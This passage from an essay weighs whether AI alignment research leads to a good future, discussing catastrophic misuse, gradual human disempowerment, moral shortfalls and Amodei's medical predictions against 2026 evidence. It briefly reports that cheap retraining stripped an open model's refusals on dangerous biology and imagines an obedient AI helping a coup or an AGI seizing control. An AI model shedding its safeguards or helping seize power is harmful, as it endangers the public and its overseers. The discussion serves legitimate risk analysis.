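Many people find the first premise hard to believe because they expect great destruction to take great effort. Nielsen's counterexample is fire, which one person can start at no cost and which can do millions or even billions of dollars of damage. Fire cost the United States about 1.9% of its GDP in 2014: $55 billion in losses and $273 billion in protection against worse ones. Most of that protection goes unnoticed because people have built it into their surroundings over a very long time. But fire hasn't ended humanity, and nobody can show that anything equally cheap and far more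 destructive exists. Nielsen describes a long email exchange with an acquaintance in which Nielsen found the hypothesis likely, the acquaintance found it extremely unlikely, and neither could prove their view.

The second premise is easier to accept. The same knowledge is often both useful and dangerous. Quantum mechanics helped scientists develop semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that could find cures for most diseases would have to understand biology well enough to do great harm with it.

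The third premise concerns alignment. AI companies already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks these safeguards are unstable because militaries, open-source developers and people who just dislike restrictions will want different limits. Removing a safeguard can also be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of retraining made an openly released model far more helpful with dangerous biology. Nielsen expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build than aligned ones, because understanding the world is simpler than deciding which parts of that understanding to withhold from whom.

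As more people become able to use a recipe for ruin, the risk that someone will use it rises, even if no individual becomes more dangerous. Suppose each person with that ability has a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year. If a thousand people have the ability, the yearly risk is about 0.01%. If a million people have it, the risk is nearly 10% a year and about 63% over a decade.

Nielsen concludes that safety belongs to a system in a particular environment, and that nobody can provide it by working on the system alone. Making matches safer helps, but fire safety also requires changes to buildings and much else. Alignment is similarly a subsidiary goal, like arm strength for a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. Some of it is probably necessary, but a swimmer who works on nothing else will end up with big arms and a poor time. (Nielsen also thinks that alignment work speeds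 up the arrival of superintelligence, which is a separate argument.)

Nielsen also presents the best reply, which is that people have usually dealt with dangerous technologies as problems appeared, as when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. With superintelligent help, governments could respond to new dangers by controlling the relevant equipment, watching for suspicious activity and developing defenses. Nielsen expects this approach to work well in the short term but is less sure about later, because a sudden jump in capability could outpace institutions, and some attacks may be much easier than any defense. Experts also get surprised, as Admiral William Leahy did after he assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, even though he had taught physics and chemistry.

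The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes raised a different objection. He argued that if the world is heading for a single dominant superintelligence, alignment is the goal after all, because that system will decide what happens, including what anyone may build. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only a subsidiary goal, and one that companies will pay for anyway. A single AI powerful enough to keep everyone from using a recipe for ruin would avoid the danger Nielsen describes, but it would also be powerful enough to enforce a dictatorship, which makes the danger of misuse more acute.

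Nielsen's argument still allows alignment to be useful. If the most capable models refuse dangerous requests, fewer people can get dangerous knowledge until others build comparable models without the safeguards. Governments and researchers can use that time to prepare. The value of the delay depends on whether they do, and on whether the first premise is true.

### People could lose influence while every system obeys

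A catastrophe might happen without a tyrant or a terrible weapon. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the longer paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describes how people could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state through ordinary decisions to use AI.

They distinguish two ways these systems come to serve people. One is deliberate control, as when people vote or choose what to buy. The other is dependence. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so they have to keep people reasonably satisfied whether or not their leaders care. Political scientists have observed what can happen without this dependence in some oil-rich states, where rulers funded by oil have less reason to listen to citizens than rulers funded by taxes.

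The argument against relying on alignment is then as follows.

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation.
2. AI will become cheaper and better than people at almost everything institutions need.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to replace people, including those that would rather not.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will drift away from human interests, and people will have less and less power to bring them back.

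Alignment with individual users doesn't stop this process. A manager asks an AI system how to cut costs, and it correctly recommends replacing half the staff. A minister asks for faster decisions and gets them by leaving out the officials who used to object. An editor asks for articles that people will read, and soon AI writes all of them. Everyone gets what they asked for, and most of them would fall behind competitors if they asked for anything else. The losses also reinforce one another. People who earn less have less to spend and less to offer politicians, so it's harder for them to get laws that protect their earnings.

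Trustworthy AI may even speed up gradual disempowerment, since a company will hesitate to hand its accounts to a system that lies. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, adds that the problem remains even where humanity would have survived the other threats, and that he knows of no good proposed solution.

The strongest reply is that people begin this process with nearly all the power and have time to react. They could tax the AI economy and share the proceeds, or reserve certain decisions for humans. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. That assumption could easily be wrong. If millions of people lost their jobs within a few years, they could still vote, and a political or economic crisis might slow AI down well before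 institutions stopped needing people.

This makes disempowerment look less inevitable, but the competition that causes it also makes it hard to stop. There is no obvious moment to act, and a country that slows down alone may fall behind. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can manage the risk, but only with a lot of research, regulation and international coordination.

Another reply is to give every person an aligned AI to represent them. This might help a good deal, but even a brilliant representative can't win much for someone who has nothing the other side needs, unless the law gives that person rights. So people would have to secure those rights while they still had bargaining power.

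Someone who makes the utopian argument can't easily deny that AI will make people unnecessary, because the promised abundance comes from AI that can do nearly all the work people do. The dispute is about whether people will secure a share of that abundance before they lose the power to insist on it.

### Even a very good future could fall far short of the best

Suppose people keep control, nobody builds a terrible weapon, and AI makes everyone rich. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the Forethought series cited in the previous section, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that even this future might capture only a small part of what humanity could achieve.

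They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "eutopia" has at least 90% of the value of such a future, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half. They measure value by comparing gambles. If a 50-50 chance of eutopia or extinction is better than a guarantee of some other future, then eutopia is more than twice as good as that future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" as a test case. A hundred billion people live on Earth or elsewhere, all extremely happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, the natural world has recovered and animals suffer very little. They think even this future, which would delight most people, could have a flaw that deprives it of most of its possible value.

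One argument starts from the premises that the value of a future depends on getting many separate things right, that one serious mistake can destroy most of that value, and that such mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. It follows that a peaceful, rich future can still fall far short of the best one unless people deliberately aim for the best.

History suggests that a society can do serious wrong without noticing. For thousands of years, most people lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, and often even the victims didn't see them as wrong. A future society might make a comparable mistake about digital minds, and no way of treating them is safe on every reasonable moral view. If it treats conscious software as property, it may wrong a population much larger than the human one. If it gives every such mind a vote, a fast-growing digital majority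 will soon be in control, and anyone who values something distinctively human may consider that a disaster too.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of around 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that.

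They don't include alignment among the factors, but suppose it is one of the five and researchers solve it perfectly, so that it equals 1. The average value of the future then doubles, from about 3% of the maximum to about 6%. Alignment research is very valuable in this model, since hardly anything else would double the value of the future, but about 94% of the possible value would still be unrealized. Alignment research is also worth more when the other factors are high, so work on alignment and work on them increase each other's value.

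The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out a serious limitation of the model. Because the factors lie between 0 and 1, the model cannot represent a future worse than nothing, such as one in which a society fills the galaxy with suffering.

The argument also depends on which moral views are plausible. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect civilization filling the Milky Way achieves only about a twenty-billionth of the possible value, because about twenty billion galaxies are within reach. Other views limit how good things can get, and on some of these, a small amount of suffering is enough to spoil a vast civilization. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a narrow group of views on which a mostly-great future is easy to reach, and they think those views have problems of their own.

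They acknowledge that, if they are right, people should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Many readers will take this odd consequence as a reason to reject the premises.

Another reply is that a narrow target isn't necessarily an unlikely one, as a sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), points out. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. People might likewise aim for the best future, or get close through compromise between groups that want different things. But according to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill calls doubt about whether anyone can make this more likely "the strongest argument against the better futures perspective".

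The most important reply in favor of the utopian defense of alignment is that a future can fall far short of the best one and still be very good. Moorhouse himself warns in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren or hollow. The common-sense utopia would more than satisfy Amodei's hopes for cured diseases and longer lives. So the argument does little to weaken the promise as AI companies usually make it. It does much more to weaken the case from astronomical stakes, which already favored working on what people will do with aligned AI.

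### "That's not real alignment"

In *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (2026), Fernando Borretti objects to answering these concerns by saying that an AI that helps a dictator, or lets people become irrelevant, isn't properly aligned. He describes a vision, common among people who build AI or work on its safety, in which people solve alignment, build superintelligence, and let it take over the world for humanity's benefit. Anyone who asks whether people would be powerless in that world is told that an aligned AI would care about human agency, and anyone who asks what happens to democracy is told that the AIs will be in charge and, being aligned, will let nothing bad happen.

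Borretti argues that defenders count any bad outcome as a failure of alignment, so their claim can't be wrong whatever happens. He concludes that we learn nothing about the future from it, and that it lets people avoid hard political and moral questions. He compares it to a plan to solve politics by finding the right totalitarian dictator, who would then choose the right successor, and so on forever. People would laugh at that plan, he writes, but many influential people accept it when the dictator is an aligned superintelligence.

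Defenders can escape the charge by choosing one definition of alignment and keeping to it. There are at least three, and solving alignment would achieve very different things under each.

| What "aligned" means | What it takes | Does a good future follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does the tasks people give it, in the way they want | Good examples and ratings of its work | Only if people give it the right tasks |
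| The AI acts on the values people hold now | Agreement on whose values count and how to combine them | Only if those values are good enough |
| The AI acts on the values people would hold after long reflection | A way to discover those values, and people willing to follow them | Yes, more or less by definition |

Companies mostly work on the first kind, because customers pay for it and because contractors can easily judge which of two emails is better. Nobody knows how to collect ratings for "create a just society". Altman defines alignment as acting towards what people collectively want over the long term, which is close to the third kind.

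The narrow definition avoids Borretti's charge completely. Researchers can test whether a model does what its users want, and "aligned AI will lead to a good future" becomes an ordinary prediction that may turn out false. But a defender of that prediction has to explain why the people in command will be decent, why dangerous knowledge won't spread and how people will keep their influence, and the definition doesn't help with any of this.

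The broad definition guarantees the good future but makes alignment much harder to achieve. Suppose there is a 60% chance that researchers solve alignment in the narrow sense, and a 10% chance that utopia follows if they do. The chance of utopia is then 6%. Defining alignment to include utopia lowers the chance of achieving alignment to 6% as well. Combining the 60% from the narrow definition with the guarantee from the broad one makes utopia look ten times as likely as it is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung notice a similar problem at leading AI companies, which often champion a broad account of alignment that may mislead people about what alignment is in practice.

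Borretti goes further and suspects that the idea of an aligned superintelligence is incoherent. That seems too strong. A perfectly fair court is also hard to imagine in detail, and good outcomes are part of its definition, but people can still use the idea to criticize actual courts. "An aligned AI would protect human agency" is likewise a reasonable design goal if someone can explain how to train for it and check the result, but it becomes a thought-terminating cliché when it replaces that explanation.

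### Can alignment's defenders fall back on necessity?

The usual response to these worries is that alignment is necessary but not sufficient for a good future. This is mostly right, but alignment is necessary only if somebody builds AGI, since people might reach a good future without AGI.

How well the response works also depends on the objection. It answers Moorhouse and MacAskill well, because alignment doesn't make the best future harder to reach and probably makes it easier. It is weaker where alignment adds to a danger, as it may by giving dictators a reliable tool or encouraging companies to replace people sooner, because something necessary for a good outcome can still do harm. In those cases defenders have to compare the danger alignment removes with the danger it adds, as in the calculation about tyranny.

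They can also argue that aligned AI would help solve the remaining problems. It could look for defenses against new weapons, help governments negotiate treaties and work through moral questions more patiently than any philosopher. This is a serious argument if superintelligence is as capable as its makers hope, because a system that could cure most diseases would probably also be useful for designing institutions.

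But this help is useful only if it reaches someone who wants it. An AI that obeys a would-be dictator will help with the coup, even if it also knows good ways to prevent one. If attackers and defenders both have capable AI, the outcome depends on which side has the easier task and which starts first. And a society that asks AI to preserve human influence gives AI another important job, so people would need to understand its advice well enough to reject it.

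Even moral advice from AI can go wrong. *No Easy Eutopia* notes that people might train their AI advisers in a biased way that leads them to convenient beliefs, such as the belief that digital minds are mere tools. The companies that own those minds would have an interest in people believing this.

According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill thinks people should aim for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. This is a more modest goal than utopia. Aligned AI would be useful there even to people who disagree about the best future, if it left them able to change course. But they would also need institutions that let them do so, and alignment research doesn't supply those.

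## Are the promised benefits credible, wanted, and dependent on AGI?

The calculations so far assume utopia has a value of 100, or a million, without specifying what it would contain. These values could be too high, because AI might not deliver the promised benefits, people might not want them, or humanity might be able to get most of them without AGI.

### What Amodei predicts

Amodei's 2024 essay is useful for testing the promise because it is unusually specific. Most of its predictions cover the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. If it arrived in 2026, those predictions should come true between 2031 and 2036.

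| Area | Prediction | Limits he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all of it | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains may persist |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases fall by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and gene editing may cure most existing cases | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may take longest |
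| Alzheimer's | Prevention, probably by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most of it | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure may be harder |
| Lifespan | Doubles to about 150 years | Nobody could confirm this within the ten years |
| Poor countries | Perhaps half of the health benefits reach even the poorest | Economic growth of 20% a year is a "dream scenario" |

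Amodei makes no such prediction for peace and democracy. He sees no strong reason to think AI favors them, and he worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance. He also expects AI to become so cheap and effective in the long run that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense", and he doesn't know what should replace it. So even this detailed version of the promise covers health much better than freedom or income.

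Amodei bases his medical predictions on an estimate that major discoveries, which come about once a year and are usually new ways to measure or alter living things, drive more than half of the progress in biology. His favorite example is CRISPR, which scientists had known about in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use to edit genes. This delay suggests that more or better researchers could have got there sooner. A few people also make a large share of these discoveries, often with little money. Amodei guesses that AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, giving biology 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is very skeptical of a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and cells and animals take time to grow.

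His figures aren't always consistent. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. He also hopes that growth of 20% a year could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person, about $13,000, in five to ten years. Starting from $2,000, that rate gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so only the end of his range comes close, and population growth would make the target harder to reach. But an 87% fall in cancer deaths would still be one of the greatest achievements in the history of medicine, so these gaps do little to weaken the general promise.

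### What the results to late 2026 show

Events up to the end of 2026 can test the reasoning behind predictions for the 2030s, especially the assumption that more intelligence quickly brings more benefits, but they can't confirm or refute the predictions themselves.

Mathematics provides the best evidence for that assumption. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. One result, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), is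 a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard questions.

This is very strong evidence that AI can make discoveries that had defeated experts. But mathematics is the field where the limits Amodei describes matter least. A proof needs no patients or laboratory animals, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language. A good idea in medicine still has to go through a long process of testing.

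The Swedish mammography trial tested a much more modest use of AI, but it measured the effect on real patients. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

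Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women (its specificity) in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. These are real benefits, and health services could have them now.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are missed at one screening and diagnosed before the next. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it. If the difference is real, AI prevents about one interval cancer for every 4,800 women screened. But the ratio between the rates, 0.88, had a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse,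 and the result met that standard. In Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Gommers notes that the study "was not powered to show superiority". The trial also doesn't show whether the women will live longer.

Researchers enrolled the last woman in December 2022 and published these results in January 2026. The gap was about three years because they had to wait for interval cancers to appear, and a more intelligent system would not have made those cancers grow faster.

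### Drugs still move at the speed of traffic

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, comes closer to what Amodei has in mind. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), says that AI identified the drug's biological target and helped design the molecule. In an early trial with 71 patients in China, people on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Some patients had liver injuries that doctors needed to monitor (Particle.news, *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial*).

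That is promising, but the trial was small and short. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the last major test before a company seeks approval. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Doctors will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

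Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, says the company can develop a drug candidate from scratch in 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he says in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). Suppose it normally takes four years to find a drug candidate and eight more to test it and get it approved. If AI cut the first stage to one year, the total would fall from twelve years to nine. Even if AI found candidates instantly, the total would still be eight years, a speed-up of 1.5 times rather than ten.

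Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. This makes sense statistically, because a trial needs roughly four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. A drug that plainly worked could need a smaller trial and win approval faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Amodei also argues that AI could find many drugs at once, so that ten times as many reached patients each year even if each took just as long.

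Both answers are reasonable, but rentosertib supports neither yet. Its Phase 3 trial has an ordinary design. And if companies tested ten times as many drugs, they would need many more patients, doctors and hospitals. AI might eventually replace some trials with accurate simulations, as Amodei hopes, but somebody would first have to show that the simulations predicted what happens in people.

Even if AI makes a country much richer, many of its people may not share in the gains. Amodei is less confident about spreading wealth than about inventing cures, and economists at his company, Anthropic, give reasons for that. In September 2026, Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gives their figures for output in January 2030: $33.56 trillion without AI, $34.10 trillion with a modest effect, $36.34 trillion with a substantial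 one and $44.44 trillion with an extreme one. The modest scenario adds less than 2%, and the extreme one adds about a third. But in the faster scenarios a larger share of the gains goes to owners of capital, and knowledge workers could face stagnant wages or lose their jobs, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

### Will people adopt AI slowly?

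Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think technology normally spreads with delays like these. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI may transform the economy as electricity did, but that this would take decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and the slow process of getting people and organizations to change how they work.

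Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The larger benefits came only after they redesigned their factories and reorganized their workers, which took about 40 years. Safety concerns slow adoption further, and hospitals have good reason to be careful. A company sold them a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but when independent researchers checked it in practice, it missed two thirds of the cases.

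The rapid uptake of chatbots is weaker evidence against this view than it looks because, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out, many people can try a technology long before they use it intensively. Brookings, a think tank, cites one survey in which 39.6% of working-age Americans used generative AI in late 2024 and another in which 56% of adults used AI tools in 2025. But only 28% used them every week.

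A large change in what people get done would be better evidence against them. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. If these estimates were right, the effect would be spreading much faster than electricity's did. But METR doubts them. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered a trial METR ran in 2025. In that trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. AI has improved a lot since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much it helps them.

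Narayanan and Kapoor also clarified what would count against their view. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with some of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. Both sides agreed that AI had so far been a normal technology, but that a strong form of AGI would not be one if companies built and deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether such a system is coming.

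The evidence to late 2026 is mixed. AI has moved much faster than the "normal technology" view would suggest in fields such as mathematics, where people can easily check an answer and use it straight away. But Narayanan and Kapoor have been largely right to expect slow progress where the benefit depends on patients, hospitals and regulators. Most of Amodei's predictions are for benefits of this slower kind, which weakens the utopian promise.

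### Whose utopia is it?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue that the promised future, even if AI could deliver it, reflects the ideals of a small group rather than what humanity wants. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL.

Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, and extropians were an especially optimistic group of them. Singularitarians expect technological change to become vastly faster. Their best-known advocate, Ray Kurzweil, expects the 21st century to bring about 20,000 years of progress. Cosmists want to spread intelligence through space. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to an online community devoted to better reasoning that grew largely around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and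 longtermists give priority to the very far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of utopia, and that they have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres see the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence in the wish to build a superior mind. They argue that companies now use the promise of a future for all humanity to excuse harm to particular people, such as poorly paid data workers, while gathering more power. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and they recommend building systems with a well-defined purpose.

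Critics call this guilt by association. Ozy Brennan objects in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the label lumps together people with very different beliefs. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), Eli Sennesh and James Hughes replied to earlier versions of the argument and defended a left-wing tradition of transhumanism that the label leaves out.

The critics are right that an idea's ancestry doesn't make it wrong. Someone can want a cure for Alzheimer's without caring what Huxley believed. The label is also a rather poor description of people who work on AI safety. It puts some who want to stop AGI in the same "bundle" as people who want it as soon as possible. Many others are engineers who just want a model to follow instructions.

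But parts of the criticism don't depend on the genealogy. Amodei's essay avoids uploaded minds and space travel, which he thinks put most people off, but it includes embryo screening to prevent mental illness and a "biological freedom" in which people control their own bodies and reproduction. He says the screening would be controversial and that not everyone will share the values behind his vision. Parents choosing freely are very different from a state that sterilizes people, but disabled people could still reasonably worry about living in a society where nearly everyone screened out conditions like theirs, and the companies building AI have not asked them. The argument about testing also doesn't depend on anyone's ideology.

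### What the public hopes for and expects

Opinion surveys give some idea of which promised benefits people want. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI. For their top three hopes, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, 36% chose helping people with disabilities, and only 23% chose technological progress in general. The most common fears were losing jobs (64%) and becoming dependent on AI for thinking (56%).

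So the medical part of the utopia is popular, but many people fear the part that is supposed to create abundance, in which AI does nearly all the work. Hopes and fears also go together in the same people. In the interviews for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, one Israeli lawyer was glad to save time by having AI review contracts but worried about losing the ability to read them. (Those interviewees were all users of Claude, Anthropic's model, so they probably like AI more than most people do.)

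Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin about a "night and day" gap between a wary public and optimistic AI experts. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements by asking American adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
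|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | over half |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% (of those who use AI at work) | 59% |

The groups roughly agreed about what AI could already do. They also agreed about its effect on jobs, in that people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. They therefore disagreed mostly about how capable AI would become and how much time it saves, rather than about economics.

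The researchers then put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median American's answers implied 5.4% economic growth in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%, according to a Korean-language summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Even 5.4% would be far above normal American growth. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap between the two figures, and METR's work gives reason to distrust those beliefs.

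It isn't obvious which group to believe. Anthropic's staff know more about the technology and have watched it improve up close. But they have a financial interest in its success, and many do the sort of work that AI does best, so their own jobs may be a poor guide to everyone else's. Neither group's expectations show what its members want, since a person may be certain that AI will soon do most of their work and be dismayed by it.

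### How much of this needs AGI?

AI companies usually present AGI as the way to get these benefits. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that it is a bad goal for researchers. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- People assume they share a goal when they mean different things by AGI.
- Vague goals lead to bad science, because nobody can say what result would prove a claim wrong.
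- Researchers treat choices about values as purely technical. What counts as intelligence, for example, partly depends on which abilities a society prizes.
- Money, fashion and luck select goals that have little merit. OpenAI's definition of AGI is about economically valuable work, and researchers chase top scores on tests that poorly reflect real use.
- The hope that a general system will handle everything lets people put off deciding what it is for.
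- The field leaves out other disciplines and communities whose knowledge it needs.

They recommend that the field pursue many specific goals instead of AGI, try several approaches to each, and have a wider range of people choose the goals. If the field needs one unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

The mathematical results are partial evidence against Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, since a company devoted to AGI produced discoveries that many specialized projects had not. But the problems were very specific, and everyone agreed on what would count as a solution. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also make a claim about how to choose research goals, but that claim doesn't show that humanity could get the promised benefits without AGI.

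Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute and advocates tool AI, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AGI is dangerous because it combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A system with only one or two of these can be a very powerful tool, and he thinks such tools could deliver most of what people want from AI. One can test this by checking which of AI's benefits so far came from such tools.

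| Result | Kind of system | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the shapes of proteins (AlphaFold) | Narrow | Chose the proteins and used the predictions |
| Breast screening (Gommers and colleagues) | Narrow | Read the scans and made the diagnoses |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Several specialized tools | Ran the laboratory work and the trials |
| Mathematical proofs (OpenAI) | Apparently a general model | Chose the problems |
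| Faster work (METR; Sacher and colleagues) | Mostly general models | Set the tasks and used the results |

All three medical results came from narrow or specialized systems. Even Amodei's main evidence that AI can transform biology is AlphaFold, which he admits is a narrow tool. This seems to favor tool AI, but the comparison is a little unfair because general models have not had time to produce medical results. Such results arrive years after the work behind them, and both the mammography trial and the search for rentosertib began before ChatGPT existed.

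The other results came mostly from general models, but they don't show that anyone needs AGI either. A model that works on a problem someone has given it and then stops is general and intelligent but not very autonomous, so in Aguirre's terms it can still be a tool. A critic could fairly reply that "tool" now covers nearly every AI system that works, and that a model able to prove famous conjectures is not far from one that could choose which conjectures to prove.

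Amodei rejects the tool AI argument on this point. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out, and invents new methods, rather than a tool for analyzing data. If people have to choose every question and approve every step, they become the bottleneck, and a tenfold speed-up looks much less likely. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems able to choose what to look at and what to try next will learn and perform better than ones that wait for instructions, so competition pushes companies to turn their tools into agents.

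This is a good argument that AGI would bring the benefits sooner, but not that it is the only way to get them. Amodei describes them as progress that human biologists would make unaided over 50 to 100 years. If tools brought that progress in 25 years instead of ten, later generations would lose little. People who are old or ill now would lose the most, because the delay could determine whether they live to benefit.

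The tool AI argument affects the case for building AGI much more than the case for aligning it. In the earlier example, which gave a future without AGI a value of zero, building AGI made sense only if the chance of alignment was above about 87%. If tools could bring a future worth 10, the chance would have to be above 96%. If they could bring one worth 15, slightly more than the 14.5 that aligned AGI was worth on average, AGI would not be worth building even if alignment were certain. That possibility is one reason some people want to ban AGI. But if somebody was going to build AGI anyway, alignment research would be just as valuable as before.

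## What is alignment research worth if no utopia follows?

Even if AI never cures most diseases or makes everyone rich, alignment research might still prevent a catastrophe, stop existing AI systems from doing damage, make ordinary products more reliable, and give governments better evidence about what companies are building. These purposes call for different kinds of research, and a project that serves one well may do little for the others.

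### Preventing a catastrophe

If somebody is going to build AGI anyway, people are better off with one that does what its makers intend than with one that takes control away from them, even if the aligned AGI leaves life much as it is. In the earlier worked example, removing utopia lowered the value of alignment research by only about 8%.

The argument doesn't depend on trillions of future people either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call a risk catastrophic if the event would kill at least 100 million people or be comparably bad. A research program that lowered the chance of such an event by a tenth of a percentage point would save at least 100,000 lives on average. American regulators commonly value each death prevented at more than $10 million when they evaluate policies such as road safety rules, and by that standard the program would be worth over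 a trillion dollars. The tenth of a percentage point is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real figure, but even a program a thousand times less effective would be worth a billion dollars.

This reason mostly supports research on systems more capable than the people overseeing them, and gives little support to work like making chatbots less wordy. Researchers might look for ways to check work that no human can judge, to find signs of deception in a model's internal activity, or to limit the damage a misaligned system can do. Avoiding a catastrophe also requires less of an AGI than creating a utopia does. The AGI has to refrain from seizing power, but it doesn't have to work out what humanity would want after centuries of reflection. Research on that question loses much of its value if no utopia is available.

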